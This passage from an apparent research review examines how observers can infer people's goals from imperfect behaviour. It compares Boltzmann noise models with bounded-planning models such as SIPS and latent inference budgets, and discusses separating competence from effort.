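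Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/p0(x))

where U(x) is the value of option x. The left-hand sum is the value she expects. The right-hand sum, known as relative entropy, is zero if she sticks to her default and grows as her choices move away from it, and 1/β is the price of moving. The solution is

p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Σ p0(y) exp(βU(y))

With β at zero, she follows her default instead of choosing at random. If the default gives every option the same probability, the model reduces to the Boltzmann formula. The Boltzmann model therefore describes someone with no useful habits, for whom every improvement on chance takes effort.

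This approach represents competence and effort separately. The default policy reflects competence, because it contains what a person has already learned from practice, and effort determines how far she can depart from it. Suppose an experienced saver's default is to pick the cheaper fund 80% of the time, while a novice's is 50%. If β times the value gap is 1 for both, the experienced saver picks the cheaper fund 92% of the time and the novice 73%. The novice would need β times the gap to be 1.39 to reach the 80% that the experienced saver achieves without thinking.

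A default policy also helps with duplicate options. Listing the bad fund ten times cut the Boltzmann prediction for the good fund from 73% to 21%. If the default gives the good fund 50% and each copy of the bad one 5%, the prediction goes back to 73%. The modeller still has to know that the ten funds are copies.

The weakness is that the price depends only on how far a person's choices move from where they started. Someone who starts at 50–50 between two options never needs more than one bit of information to become certain. Fitting β to the savers at S = 10 gives a price of 5 units per bit. Certainty is worth 5 units more than guessing at those stakes, and the best compromise is to acquire 0.28 bits and be right 80% of the time. At S = 100 certainty is worth 50 units more than guessing, but the price per bit is still 5, so the saver acquires almost the whole bit and her errors nearly vanish.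 A chess player would face the same price for seeing an obvious capture as for seeing a six-move manoeuvre. Ortega and Braun leave the connection to computing time and memory for future work.

One fix is to replace the penalty on information with a fixed limit. A saver who can use at most 0.28 bits per decision is right 80% of the time whatever the stakes. Another fix is to let the default give some options zero probability. No value of β can raise that probability, which fairly describes a beginner who never considers the manoeuvre. But within a single decision, neither fix reproduces the behaviour of saver A, who improves as the stakes rise and then levels off.

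Ortega and Braun also interpret β more concretely as a number of samples. A person draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number so far. In their example, the numbers run from 1 to 10 and each draw subtracts 0.02 from her result. Her best plan is to stop after about 35 draws, when another draw would gain her less than 0.02. She needs no theory of her own limits to behave this way. The urn's contents represent her competence, and the number of draws represents her effort. An expert does well in a few draws because her urn holds better options.

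So far β has been a fixed number, but thinking and experience may both change it. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, model a person who is unsure how good each action is. She can spend effort reasoning about it, and she also learns from the results of her actions. Her choices follow the Boltzmann formula, but they are more random when she is less sure, because trying things out is useful only while she has something to learn. Her β tends to rise as she becomes surer, so a high β could come from an hour of hard thought or from years of practice. Some of her apparent mistakes are experiments, and an observer who doesn't know how much she has learned could easily misread them.

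### Can a suitable cost explain any behaviour?

If the modeller is free to choose the cost of thinking, almost any behaviour can look optimal. A saver who is right 80% of the time at S = 10 fits the toy model with any c above 0.8, if κ/k is set to 10 × (c − 0.8). Guessing is also optimal if the cost of thinking is high enough.

Several commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths object that modellers have too much freedom in choosing which limits to assume. Bates, Sims and Jacobs complain that the scarce resource changes between models, from time in models of decisions to storage in models of memory and the number of variables in models of reasoning. They fear that this freedom leads to "just-so" theorising, and would prefer to use one limit everywhere, on how much information a system can carry. Ma and Woodford point out that some models set a hard limit on a resource while others let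 people use more of it with a penalty that grows with use, and that the two kinds of model make different predictions when the environment changes. Davis and Marcus think that the claim that people use their limited resources optimally is either empty or false. They argue that it is empty if any limit counts, because whatever the brain does is then optimal given how the brain is built. But if the claim means that people balance effort against results optimally, they find it hard to see why some people have died taking selfies and why parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords.

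Lieder and Griffiths reply that they use optimality to generate hypotheses and don't claim that people are rational. Limits such as processing speed and memory capacity are real properties of the brain, so researchers should measure them in separate tests. Where that isn't possible, they should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't built to explain. Lieder and Griffiths admit that the limits are hard to measure, which makes the models hard to refute in practice. They answer Davis and Marcus by saying that a strategy can be best on average and still fail badly in particular cases.

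That last answer is logically sound, but it doesn't help a value learner much, because the learner often has to interpret a particular case. If the best strategy sometimes fails, the learner can't distinguish a failure from an unusual goal without information about when failures occur.

A dispute about a weight illusion illustrates the worry. Mandelbaum and colleagues describe people who lift a 250-gram box, then lift it again together with two 30-gram boxes, and report that the single box feels heavier than all three together. They argue that no rational process could produce this judgement. Lieder and Griffiths responded with a model that reproduces the illusion. In it, people estimate volume and density separately, shift each estimate towards typical values, and multiply the two. The explanation is reasonable, but they built the model after they knew the result, so it provides little evidence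 about whether the method could ever fail.

A better kind of evidence comes from a computer search for the best low-effort ways to choose among gambles. The search found a previously undescribed strategy, which is to look only at what each gamble pays in the most probable outcome and take the first one that pays enough. According to the search, this strategy was best when the stakes were low and one outcome was much more probable than the rest. A follow-up experiment could well have contradicted this, but people used the strategy specifically in the kinds of problems where it was the best choice.

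Researchers can also try to measure the cost of effort directly. Masís and colleagues describe a test in which people choose between a hard task and an easier one that pays less. If someone turns down $10 for the hard task once the easy one pays $7, avoiding the extra effort is worth $3 to her. But someone who expects to get better at the hard task may choose it even at equal pay, so a cost measured on one task may be wrong for another.

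The toy model can also be shown to be wrong, provided that the cost of thinking stays fixed. Saver A's accuracy at S = 10 and S = 100 determines c and κ/k, and the model then predicts 86.7% at S = 30. If she scores 75% there, the model is wrong. A modeller who lets κ change with the stakes can explain the 75% too, but can't then predict her accuracy at the next level. Letting κ vary is more dangerous when the goal is also unknown, because either a higher cost of thinking or a different goal could explain the same surprising choice. A value learner should therefore estimate the cost from something other than the choice it is trying to interpret.

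## Does modelling limited planning recover goals better than modelling noise?

Each saver in the toy model made a single choice, so one formula for accuracy could describe her limits. Many goals take dozens of steps, and a mistake at the third step may not show until the thirtieth. An observer can handle such tasks by simulating the person's planning. It runs a planner that stops early for each goal the person might have, and checks which goal leads the planner to act as the person did. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm of this kind, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). In the paper's examples, SIPS recovers the goals of agents whose plans fail, while a Boltzmann observer does not. The evidence on other behaviour is mixed, and one noise model usually identified the right goal more often than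 SIPS did.

### An agent that plans a little, acts and plans again

The clearest test world is a maze game called Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent wants one of three coloured gems, doors block some of the routes, and each key opens one door and is then used up. SIPS assumes that the agent works in a loop:

1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which is the number of positions it will examine before it acts. After each position it carries on with probability q, and it gives up once it has chosen to stop r times. The average budget is r × q/(1 − q), or 38 positions when r is 2 and q is 0.95.
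2. It searches for a route with a noisy version of A* ("A star"), a standard route-finding method. A* gives each position a score f, the steps needed to reach it plus an estimate of the steps still to go. The estimate comes from a heuristic, h. Ordinary A* always examines the position with the lowest score next. The noisy version picks each position with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where γ (gamma) is the search noise. If two positions score 10 and 11, an agent with γ = 0.1 picks the better one about 22,000 times as often as the other, and an agent with γ = 0.5 picks it about 7 times as often.
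3. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last position it examined, even if that path stops short of the gem.
4. It follows the path without further thought. It returns to the first step when the path ends or when something unexpected happens.

The exponential in the second step is the Boltzmann formula again, but here it governs which position the agent thinks about next, and the agent's moves follow its plan. One bad plan can therefore produce a run of bad moves, whereas in the standard model each one is a separate random error.

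The heuristic explains what kind of mistakes the agent makes. A simple one for the maze counts the squares between the agent and the gem, ignoring walls and doors. By that measure, opening a door on the direct line to the gem is progress, even if it uses the agent's last key. A longer search would show that the agent needs the key later, but an agent with a small search budget may stop before discovering this.

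### The observer runs many copies of the agent

SIPS keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a candidate goal and a partial plan for reaching it. The main tests used ten per goal. Whenever the real agent moves, the simulated agent in each hypothesis takes its next planned step, and SIPS multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the probability of the observed position given the simulated one. At the settings used in the tests, a simulated agent that is one square off gets about 1/3,000 of the weight of one in the right square. The probability of a goal is its hypotheses' share of the total weight.

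A simulated agent plans only when its current path runs out, so the observer doesn't have to plan a complete route to every goal in advance. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, SIPS duplicates them and drops the rest. An optional repair step can bring back a discarded goal near the agent's current position, or replan from the moment a simulated path diverged from the real one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues needed this step for plans that go badly wrong, but left it out of their main accuracy tests.

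### Which settings are effort and which are competence?

The settings r and q, which the paper calls persistence, determine how long the agent searches, so they represent effort. The heuristic and the search noise determine how much the agent gains from each position it examines, so they represent competence.

This mapping is an interpretation, since the paper doesn't present its model as a theory of competence and effort. A co-author, posting as xuan, suggested it in a comment on adamShimi's *Focus* (2020), a blog post about agents that are bad at achieving their goals. The comment roughly linked the budget to effort and the heuristic to competence. Counting search noise as competence goes beyond the comment and is easier to dispute, because someone may examine unpromising positions out of carelessness.

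The model also lacks two features that mattered for the savers. Its search budget doesn't depend on the stakes, so the agent searches no harder for a gem worth ten times as much. Poor competence also only slows the agent down, because even a noisy search with a bad heuristic will find a route to the gem, if one exists, given a large enough budget. No agent in the model therefore resembles saver A, who would still choose wrongly 10% of the time after unlimited thought.

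### A gem locked out of reach

In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, an agent is trying to reach the blue gem. It picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and turns towards the first door on the way to the blue gem. Opening that door uses up its only key, and it can go no further. SIPS assigns a high probability to the blue gem when the agent turns towards the door, and the probability stays high after the key is gone. Simulated agents that plan only a little way ahead make the same mistake when their goal is the blue gem, so the mistake is evidence for that goal.

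The Boltzmann observer ranks the red gem first even after the agent has wasted its key, partly because rewards in this model lose 10% of their value with every step of delay. Moves towards a distant gem therefore gain little value, and the formula treats them as close to random. If the agent can step only forward or back, the settings used for this example give a forward step a probability of 65% when the gem is 5 steps away and 53% when it is 20 steps away. Each step towards both gems then raises the odds that the nearer gem is the goal by 22%, and these increases compound.

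The other part is that the observer plans perfectly to work out what each move is worth before applying the Boltzmann formula. If the goal is the blue gem, wasting the key is disastrous, so the formula gives it a low probability. The observer can't represent an agent that doesn't know the move is disastrous. Once no gem can be reached, every move is worth the same under every goal, so further moves give no more information about the goal.

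A second example shows that the problem also occurs without the discounting. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gave its Boltzmann observer a fixed cost per step instead. The agent wants a red gem behind two doors, and it opens the first door with its key when it should have collected two more keys. People who watched the animation recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, and so did an observer based on SIPS. At that moment, the Boltzmann observer lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, because the yellow gem was now the only one the agent could reach without a key. A robot assistant with this observer might lead the agent to the yellow gem instead of fetching a key for the second door.

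### Agreement with human judges

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also showed people ten maze runs, six of which were inefficient or failed, and asked them every six steps how likely each gem was to be the goal. The average human judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann observer. This was a pilot study, with 8 participants according to the main text and 5 according to the supplement.

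An observer model can agree with human judges and still infer the wrong goal, because the judges have limits too. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, asked 47 people to guess what an agent was building from the parts it had collected so far. Their judgements correlated at 0.77 with a model that considered every possible plan, and at 0.92 with one that favoured plans that were easy to predict. In one of the paper's illustrations, perfect reasoning points to a green door, but people often infer an orange one. Since an observer can score well on agreement by copying such mistakes, the more important test for value learning is how often it finds the true goal.

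### How often each method finds the true goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured this in four domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger to one of three places. Doors, Keys & Gems also has three goals. In Block Words, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, a hacker tries to carry out one of 20 sets of attacks on computer servers.

The experiments compared SIPS with two versions of Bayesian IRL, both with Boltzmann noise. The ordinary version estimates the value of each situation by sampling situations at random. The privileged version is given all the test runs in advance and concentrates its calculations on the situations that occur in them. This would be impossible in live use, but it gives the Boltzmann model a fairer chance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter, half and three quarters of a run.

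| Domain | SIPS | Boltzmann, ordinary | Boltzmann, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53%, 56%, 67% | 33%, 42%, 92% | 42%, 44%, 86% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74%, 74%, 74% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 44%, 60%, 80% |
| Block Words | 78%, 84%, 91% | 42%, 49%, 56% | 73%, 80%, 96% |
| Intrusion Detection | 65%, 87%, 87% | 5%, 5%, 5% | 94%, 100%, 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than chance in the maze and in Intrusion Detection, but this is weak evidence about how people make mistakes. Intrusion Detection has about 10^30 possible situations, and 250,000 rounds of sampling weren't enough to estimate their values. The privileged version is the better comparison. SIPS was ahead of it after a quarter and half of a run in three domains, but the privileged version was ahead in all four after three quarters, and throughout in Intrusion Detection. SIPS usually gave the true goal a higher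 probability. In Block Words, for example, that probability was 90% after three quarters of a run, compared with 45% for the privileged version.

The test data also favoured SIPS. Some runs followed the best route. The others came from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own agent model, with the same persistence and search noise that SIPS assumed, so the results on those runs show how well SIPS works if its account of planning is correct.

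The supplement tests a stronger baseline, which applies noise to whole plans. A plan's probability falls exponentially with the number of steps it takes beyond the shortest route. This baseline has no search budget and no account of why people plan badly, yet on runs from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own agent model, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS at 10 of the 12 points measured (three in each domain). It needed up to 30 times as much computation per step, because it works out a new best route to every goal after every move. It also assumes that every goal is still within reach, so in the blue gem example it fell back to equal probabilities for all three gems. This comparison suggests that the main benefits of modelling limited planning are speed and the ability to interpret failures, since average accuracy was often better without it.

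Only a small part of the data came from people, five pilot participants who each completed 30 tasks. Three quarters of the way through a run, SIPS ranked the participant's true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in Block Words. The paper doesn't give the noise models' scores on these runs, so we can't tell from it which approach recovers human goals better. The experimenters also recorded only runs in which the person reached the goal, which leaves out the failures that SIPS is best suited to explain.

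### What happens when the observer assumes the wrong limits

In a further test, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues changed the simulated agents but kept the observer's assumptions fixed at r = 2, q = 0.95 and γ = 0.1. The table shows how often the observer ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a run. The average budgets come from the formula above.

| Simulated agent | Dimension | Maze | Block Words |
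|---|---|---|---|
| As the observer assumed (average budget 38) | – | 73% | 87% |
| r = 4 (average budget 76) | Effort | 73% | 90% |
| r = 1 (average budget 19) | Effort | 60% | 90% |
| q = 0.9 (average budget 18) | Effort | 60% | 83% |
| q = 0.8 (average budget 8) | Effort | 53% | 70% |
| γ = 0.02 (less noise) | Competence | 77% | 87% |
| γ = 0.5 (more noise) | Competence | 67% | 83% |
| Better heuristic | Competence | 90% | – |
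| Cruder heuristic | Competence | – | 43% |

The observer generally inferred goals less accurately when agents searched less or searched badly. This may be because its assumptions no longer fitted the agents, or because the agents behaved too erratically for any observer to infer their goals.

The supplement helps to separate these reasons, because it also varies what the observer assumes about the same kind of agent. When the observer assumed the right value, accuracy rose from 53% to 73% for maze agents with q = 0.8 and from 60% to 80% for those with r = 1, so the wrong assumption about effort had lowered accuracy. The cruder heuristic in Block Words only counts how many parts of the goal are still missing, and the goals of agents that used it were hard to infer whichever heuristic the observer assumed. An observer that assumed the right one scored 37%, slightly worse than one that didn't.

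Accuracy fell most when the observer made a wrong assumption about the agent's competence. When Block Words agents used the better heuristic, an observer that assumed the same heuristic inferred the goal correctly 77% of the time, but one that assumed the cruder heuristic did so only 33% of the time. Wrong assumptions about search noise had a smaller effect. For maze agents with γ = 0.02, assuming γ = 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90% to 77%.

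These figures are rough. Nearly all are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 runs per result, so a gap of three points may reflect a single run. The main text and the supplement also disagree in places. For example, the main text reports that accuracy in the maze rose to 90% when the agents had a better heuristic than the observer assumed. The supplement gives 80% for that combination, and 90% only when the observer assumed the better heuristic too. Even so, an observer that was right about effort but wrong about competence, or the reverse, could lose 20 points or more of accuracy in inferring the goal.

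### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary and colleagues extended the SIPS agent so that it also makes two kinds of mistake that don't depend on how far ahead it plans. It can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" when its goal is "pear". It can also do something it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place or walking one step too far.

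Alanqary and colleagues compared people's judgements about goals with those of the extended model, the Boltzmann model, and versions of the extended model with one kind of mistake removed. In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 maze runs, and in the second, 27 people each watched 10 of 16 Block Words runs, not counting participants who failed comprehension checks or scored too low. Participants earned more money when they gave the true goal a higher probability. In the maze experiment, the extended model included only mistakes in planning and action, because the goals were too simple to confuse.

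The full model matched people best overall, with correlations of 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words. The misspelled tower "paer" shows why goal confusion mattered. People and the full model rated "pear" as more likely, but the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to a word like "reap", which was fewer moves away.

The full model wasn't the best in every case. In the maze, the Boltzmann model and the version without limited planning fitted slightly better when the only mistakes were stray actions. In Block Words, other models did slightly better than the full one on both mistaken plans and mistaken actions. The Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans there, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which looks much like a mistaken action. Modelling limited planning seems to matter most when a bad plan lasts for many steps or can't be undone.

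In the maze, the Boltzmann model fitted best at the lowest of the six settings that Alanqary and colleagues tried. At that setting, a move one step worse than another is only 12% less likely, so the model could match people's judgements only by treating the agent as nearly random. An even lower setting might have fitted slightly better.

The extra kinds of mistake don't fit neatly into competence or effort. Alanqary and colleagues attribute unplanned actions to "carelessness or lack of motor control". Their model uses a single number for both, although carelessness concerns effort and motor control concerns competence. In Block Words, 70% of participants noticed when a mistake had occurred, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. People may be able to infer a goal well without knowing exactly what went wrong.

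### Later work mixes planning with noise

Newer versions of the approach add Boltzmann noise back to the choice of action. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the agent estimates the value of each move by running a deterministic search with a fixed budget, then chooses a move with the Boltzmann formula. Such an agent can still lock a gem out of reach, because a short search can overrate the move that does so, and it can also make slips because its choice is random. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn written rules and pictures into a simulated world, then infers goals with an extension of SIPS. Its agents also choose moves with the Boltzmann formula. In four versions of the maze with different rules for keys, its inferences correlated with human judgements at between 0.74 and 0.79, about as high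 as the correlations between two halves of the participants.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies the idea to robots. A robot watches someone do a task one to three times and must then do it with different objects in a different layout. A vision-language model proposes short programs that might describe the person's goal, such as putting utensils in a pot upright in order of size. A planner then scores each program by how sensible the demonstration would have been for someone with that goal. A detour counts as evidence of a further goal only if a more direct route was available.

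The scoring uses two Boltzmann constants, one for how reliably the person picks a good strategy and one for how efficiently she carries it out. For example, she might place a mug straight onto a coaster or pull the coaster closer first. A strategy scores well if there are many good ways to execute it, so the model predicts that people will avoid strategies that work only with perfect movements.

Scoring demonstrations by rationality greatly improved success rates. On 25 spatial tasks in a simple simulated world, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the image-and-text model refined its own guesses without the planner's scores. On four longer tasks with a real robot arm, removing the scores cut the success rate of the resulting plans from 57% to 10%. The two constants separate strategy from execution, but neither measures how long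 the person thought, so someone who planned for a minute and someone who saw the answer at once could have the same pair. Zandonati and colleagues also didn't compare two constants with one, so the gain may come entirely from scoring demonstrations by rationality.

*Goal Recognition with Timing Information* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2023) comes closer to modelling effort by giving the observer the time a person takes before each move. Its simulated planner thinks longer when its two best moves look about equally good, so a long pause is evidence for a goal that makes the current decision hard. In simulations of ten domains, the observer saw only the first quarter of each run. On a scale where random guessing scores 10 and lower is better, adding planning times improved the observer's score from 6.1 to 3.8. When the observer used a different timing model from the one that generated the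 times, its score worsened to 7.5.

The method also worked on people. Fifty participants solved Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes a box to a target. The first move was always forced, so it didn't reveal which of four targets the person had. An observer that used only the moves gave the true target an average rank of 2.5, the same as guessing, while one that used the time before the first move gave it 1.75. Zhang and colleagues assumed the same planner for everyone, although they noticed that some participants seemed to work out the whole route and others only the next few moves. Their observer could therefore infer a hard target when the person had an easy one but was slow to plan.

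### The missing comparison

No study published by December 2026 appears to have tested whether separating competence from effort improves goal inference. Such a test would need recordings of people whose goals the experimenter knows and the observer doesn't. One observer would fit only a search budget to each person, another only a heuristic or search noise, and a third would fit both. The experimenter would then compare the probabilities the three observers gave to the true goals on runs not used for fitting. In the SIPS accuracy tests, the observer took all these settings as given. Alanqary and colleagues tried two values each for r, q and γ and chose the combination that best matched the average human judge, so they didn't estimate any individual agent's limits.

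Other work includes parts of the design. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) infers a budget along with the reward, but has no separate measure of competence. Felso's doctoral dissertation infers several costs of planning for each person, such as the cost of looking further ahead, but doesn't infer their goals. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers which actions a partner is able to carry out, which is a form of competence, but not how hard the partner thinks. Some recent work on goal inference doesn't model error. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a robot assumes that a person never makes a mistake, and chooses actions that will make her next move more informative about her goal.

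## Does an inferred thinking budget measure effort or skill?

SIPS relies on assumptions about how long people search, and it loses accuracy when those assumptions are wrong. One remedy is to estimate the search budget from behaviour. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas treat the budget as a hidden runtime, the number of planning steps a person takes before acting. In their chess data, the inferred budget rises with skill. It may therefore not measure effort alone, since a player who gets more out of each step can look just like one who takes more steps.

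### A planner with a hidden runtime

A planner with a limited runtime can miss a valuable option because it is hard to find, which cannot happen in the Boltzmann model. In an example from Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, an agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one becomes harder to find but not longer.

Their model sorts people into groups, such as chess players of similar strength. Before each action, a person draws a budget b from her group's distribution, plans for b steps and acts on the result. An observer can't see b, so it adds up the possibilities:

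P(action | situation) = Σ P(b | group) × P(action | situation, reward, b)

where the sum runs over every budget. Suppose a group of chess players searches briefly 70% of the time and at length 30% of the time. If a brief search finds a six-move manoeuvre 5% of the time and a long one 90%, the group will find it in 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 30.5% of cases. Both searches may find an obvious capture 95% of the time, so the model can predict different error rates for two moves that are worth the same. To fit it, the researchers look for the reward and the budget distributions that make the recorded actions most probable.

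When the sum covers budgets from 1 to 20, a single 20-step run of an anytime algorithm gives the answers for all 20, because it passes through every smaller budget on its way to the largest. Running the planner separately for each budget would take 210 steps. If each step takes about the same amount of computation, the single run needs about a tenth as much.

### Mazes and colours

The first test simulated five agents in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The agents had budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps. Each agent looked as far ahead as its budget allowed, used a heuristic based on the exits' distances and rewards to score the positions it could reach, and chose a move with the Boltzmann formula. The budget model predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time and the Boltzmann model 20%. The budget model recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while fitting the Boltzmann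 model gave roughly the same beta for every agent.

The inferred rewards seem to have been less accurate, though Jacob, Gupta and Andreas don't report how close they were to the true ones. They suggest that errors in the rewards explain all the remaining wrong predictions, but randomness in the agents' moves probably explains some of them. The test also didn't examine skill. All five agents used the same heuristic, and the observer knew its form, so the agents differed only in effort.

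The second test used records of 948 games between people. A speaker saw three colours and described one of them so that a listener could pick it out. She might call a bluish purple "purple" if the other two were red and green, but "blue" if one of the others was a more typical purple. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. With a budget of zero, the speaker uses words literally, and with a budget of one, she works out how a literal listener would understand each description.

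This is the only one of the three tests that checks whether a model can recover what a real person had in mind, in this case the colour she was describing. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the figures were 82.7% and 83.5%. A model that took every description literally scored 83.3%, so reasoning about the other player made little difference to accuracy.

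The inferred budgets differed more than the accuracies did. Speakers appeared to go beyond literal meanings only in the hardest rounds, which suggests they put in more effort when they needed to. But the least successful pairs appeared entirely literal and the more successful ones only partly so, which suggests a difference in skill. The measure of skill is also ambiguous, because it is a pair's success rate, which should rise with effort too.

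### In chess, one number rises for several reasons

The third test used chess games from the website Lichess, where each player has a rating that rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above her opponent wins about 75% of the time. The budget was the number of positions that Monte Carlo tree search, a method that concentrates on promising lines of play, examined. A neural network trained on about six million human moves guided the search by predicting likely moves and estimating who was winning. The researchers fitted budgets to 50,000 other moves and tested the predictions on 12,040 more.

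The rival model in this test also used tree search, so it wasn't a Boltzmann model. Instead of a budget, it fitted a constant for how much a player trusts her first instinct over the results of her search. With players grouped by rating, the budget model predicted 44.17% of moves and the rival 43.77%, a difference of about 48 moves. The network without search predicted 42.06%.

The inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas treat the player's rating as a sign of skill and the other two as signs of task difficulty. But extra time also lets the same person think for longer, so the increase with time probably reflects effort as well. A high budget could therefore reflect skill, difficulty or effort, and the number alone doesn't show which.

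The link between inferred budget and skill could arise even if strong players thought no longer than weak ones. The model uses the same network to evaluate positions for every player. If an expert sees immediately that a position is lost, the model may need to search many more positions before it avoids that position too. Its best-fitting budget for her is then large, even if she thought for only a second. The toy model of the two savers had a similar ambiguity between speed of thought and effort. Strong players may also search more, but the inferred budgets can't show whether they do.

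The opponent's rating adds less information than it seems to, because Lichess usually pairs players of similar strength. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) tabulates 117 million games from 2024, mostly in rating bands 100 points wide. In 97% of them, the two players were in the same band or neighbouring ones. The budget may therefore rise with the opponent's rating largely because players who face higher-rated opponents tend to have higher ratings themselves.

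A better test of effort would estimate a budget for each combination of rating and time limit, and give each rating band its own network for judging positions. It would still not test goal inference. The researchers assumed everyone wanted to win, and fixed the estimates of who was winning before fitting any budgets.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, learn a reward and a planning depth from the same human behaviour, and let the depth change from moment to moment. They start from adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One controls a simulated agent, and the other learns to tell the agent's actions from the participants'. The second network contains an estimate of the reward, which the agent is trained on. As the two networks improve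 in turn, the agent's behaviour should become more like the participants'.

The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead train several agents on one shared reward. Each agent adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond that. After this training, a further network, the router, gives each planning depth h a weight that depends on the situation:

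P(action | situation) = Σ P(h | situation) × P(action | situation, h)

This is the same kind of sum as in the budget model, except that the weights depend on the situation rather than the person's group.

In one dataset, 52 people crossed a simulated road. They gained points for progress and finishing early, and lost points for collisions. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway and earned points more quickly the faster they drove. The depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps for the crossing and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the participant's in episodes held out of training.

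| Method | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, same weights throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, weights change with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, without a reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the road crossing, most of the improvement over the standard method came with a single limited depth, although that version also defines the reward slightly differently. On the highway, about half of the improvement came from letting the weights change with the situation. Direct imitation predicted best in both tasks, and on the highway a simple rule based on the time to a collision did equally well, so predicting actions in these tasks doesn't require a reward.

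### Better predictions with much the same goals

A value learner needs the reward, and the new method changed the inferred reward little. Its rewards had an average correlation with the standard method's of about 0.75 on the road crossing and 0.86 on the highway. Two training runs of the new method correlated with each other at about 0.80 on the road crossing and 0.87 on the highway, and two runs of the standard method at about 0.85 and 0.83. Changing the assumption about foresight altered the inferred reward only a little more than running the same method again.

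Kim and colleagues present this as evidence that the shared reward is consistent. For goal inference, it could mean that assuming unlimited foresight caused little error in these tasks, or that both methods are wrong in the same way. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so the correlations can't show which explanation is right.

The training procedure also meant that varying the depth weights with the situation could not change the inferred goals. The researchers weighted every depth equally while learning the reward and fitted the router only afterwards, so the two versions with several depths share exactly the same reward. Varying the weights did improve predictions, by 3.0 points on the road crossing and 4.3 on the highway.

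Both methods separated what people wanted from what they did. The researchers divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, according to the pedestrian's position and the distance to the nearest car. In all ten, the learned reward was higher for moving forward than for standing still, although in six of them participants stood still more often than they moved forward. A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass still wants to cross, but a machine that only imitated her actions would have no estimate of what she wants.

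Like effort, the inferred depth changes within a person from one decision to the next. Near vehicles, the model gave more weight to short planning depths on the road crossing and to long ones on the highway. But these weights describe which simulated agents best match the participants' actions, and nobody measured how much the participants thought. A person may also move differently near a car because a different move is appropriate there. On the highway, estimates of how much each participant's depth shifted near a car were only weakly reproducible between training runs (0.17–0.28). Kim and colleagues suggest putting participants under time pressure to test whether the inferred depth reflects foresight.

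### Attention can be inferred when the reward is known

Runtime and planning depth aren't the only limits that an observer could try to infer. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models limited memory, and in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee and colleagues model limited attention. Their simulated driver chooses which objects to consider before she sets off, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability that she chooses a particular set of objects is proportional to

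exp(value of the resulting drive − number of objects + habit)

The first two terms compare the benefit of attention with the effort it takes, so they describe how much effort the situation deserves. The habit term makes some kinds of object more or less likely to get attention regardless of how much they matter. Someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it. This habit is closer to competence, because the driver brings it to every journey.

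Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to recover those habits from 125 short drives each. They recovered habits involving ice and traffic cones well, but those involving parked cars less well. A driver who hits a parked car loses 100 points and the drive ends, so drivers tend to attend to parked cars whatever their habits. Habits are therefore hard to measure for the objects that are most dangerous to ignore. In a second test, the researchers placed 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes. About twelve minutes of driving each was enough to recover three habits involving the relative movement of other vehicles.

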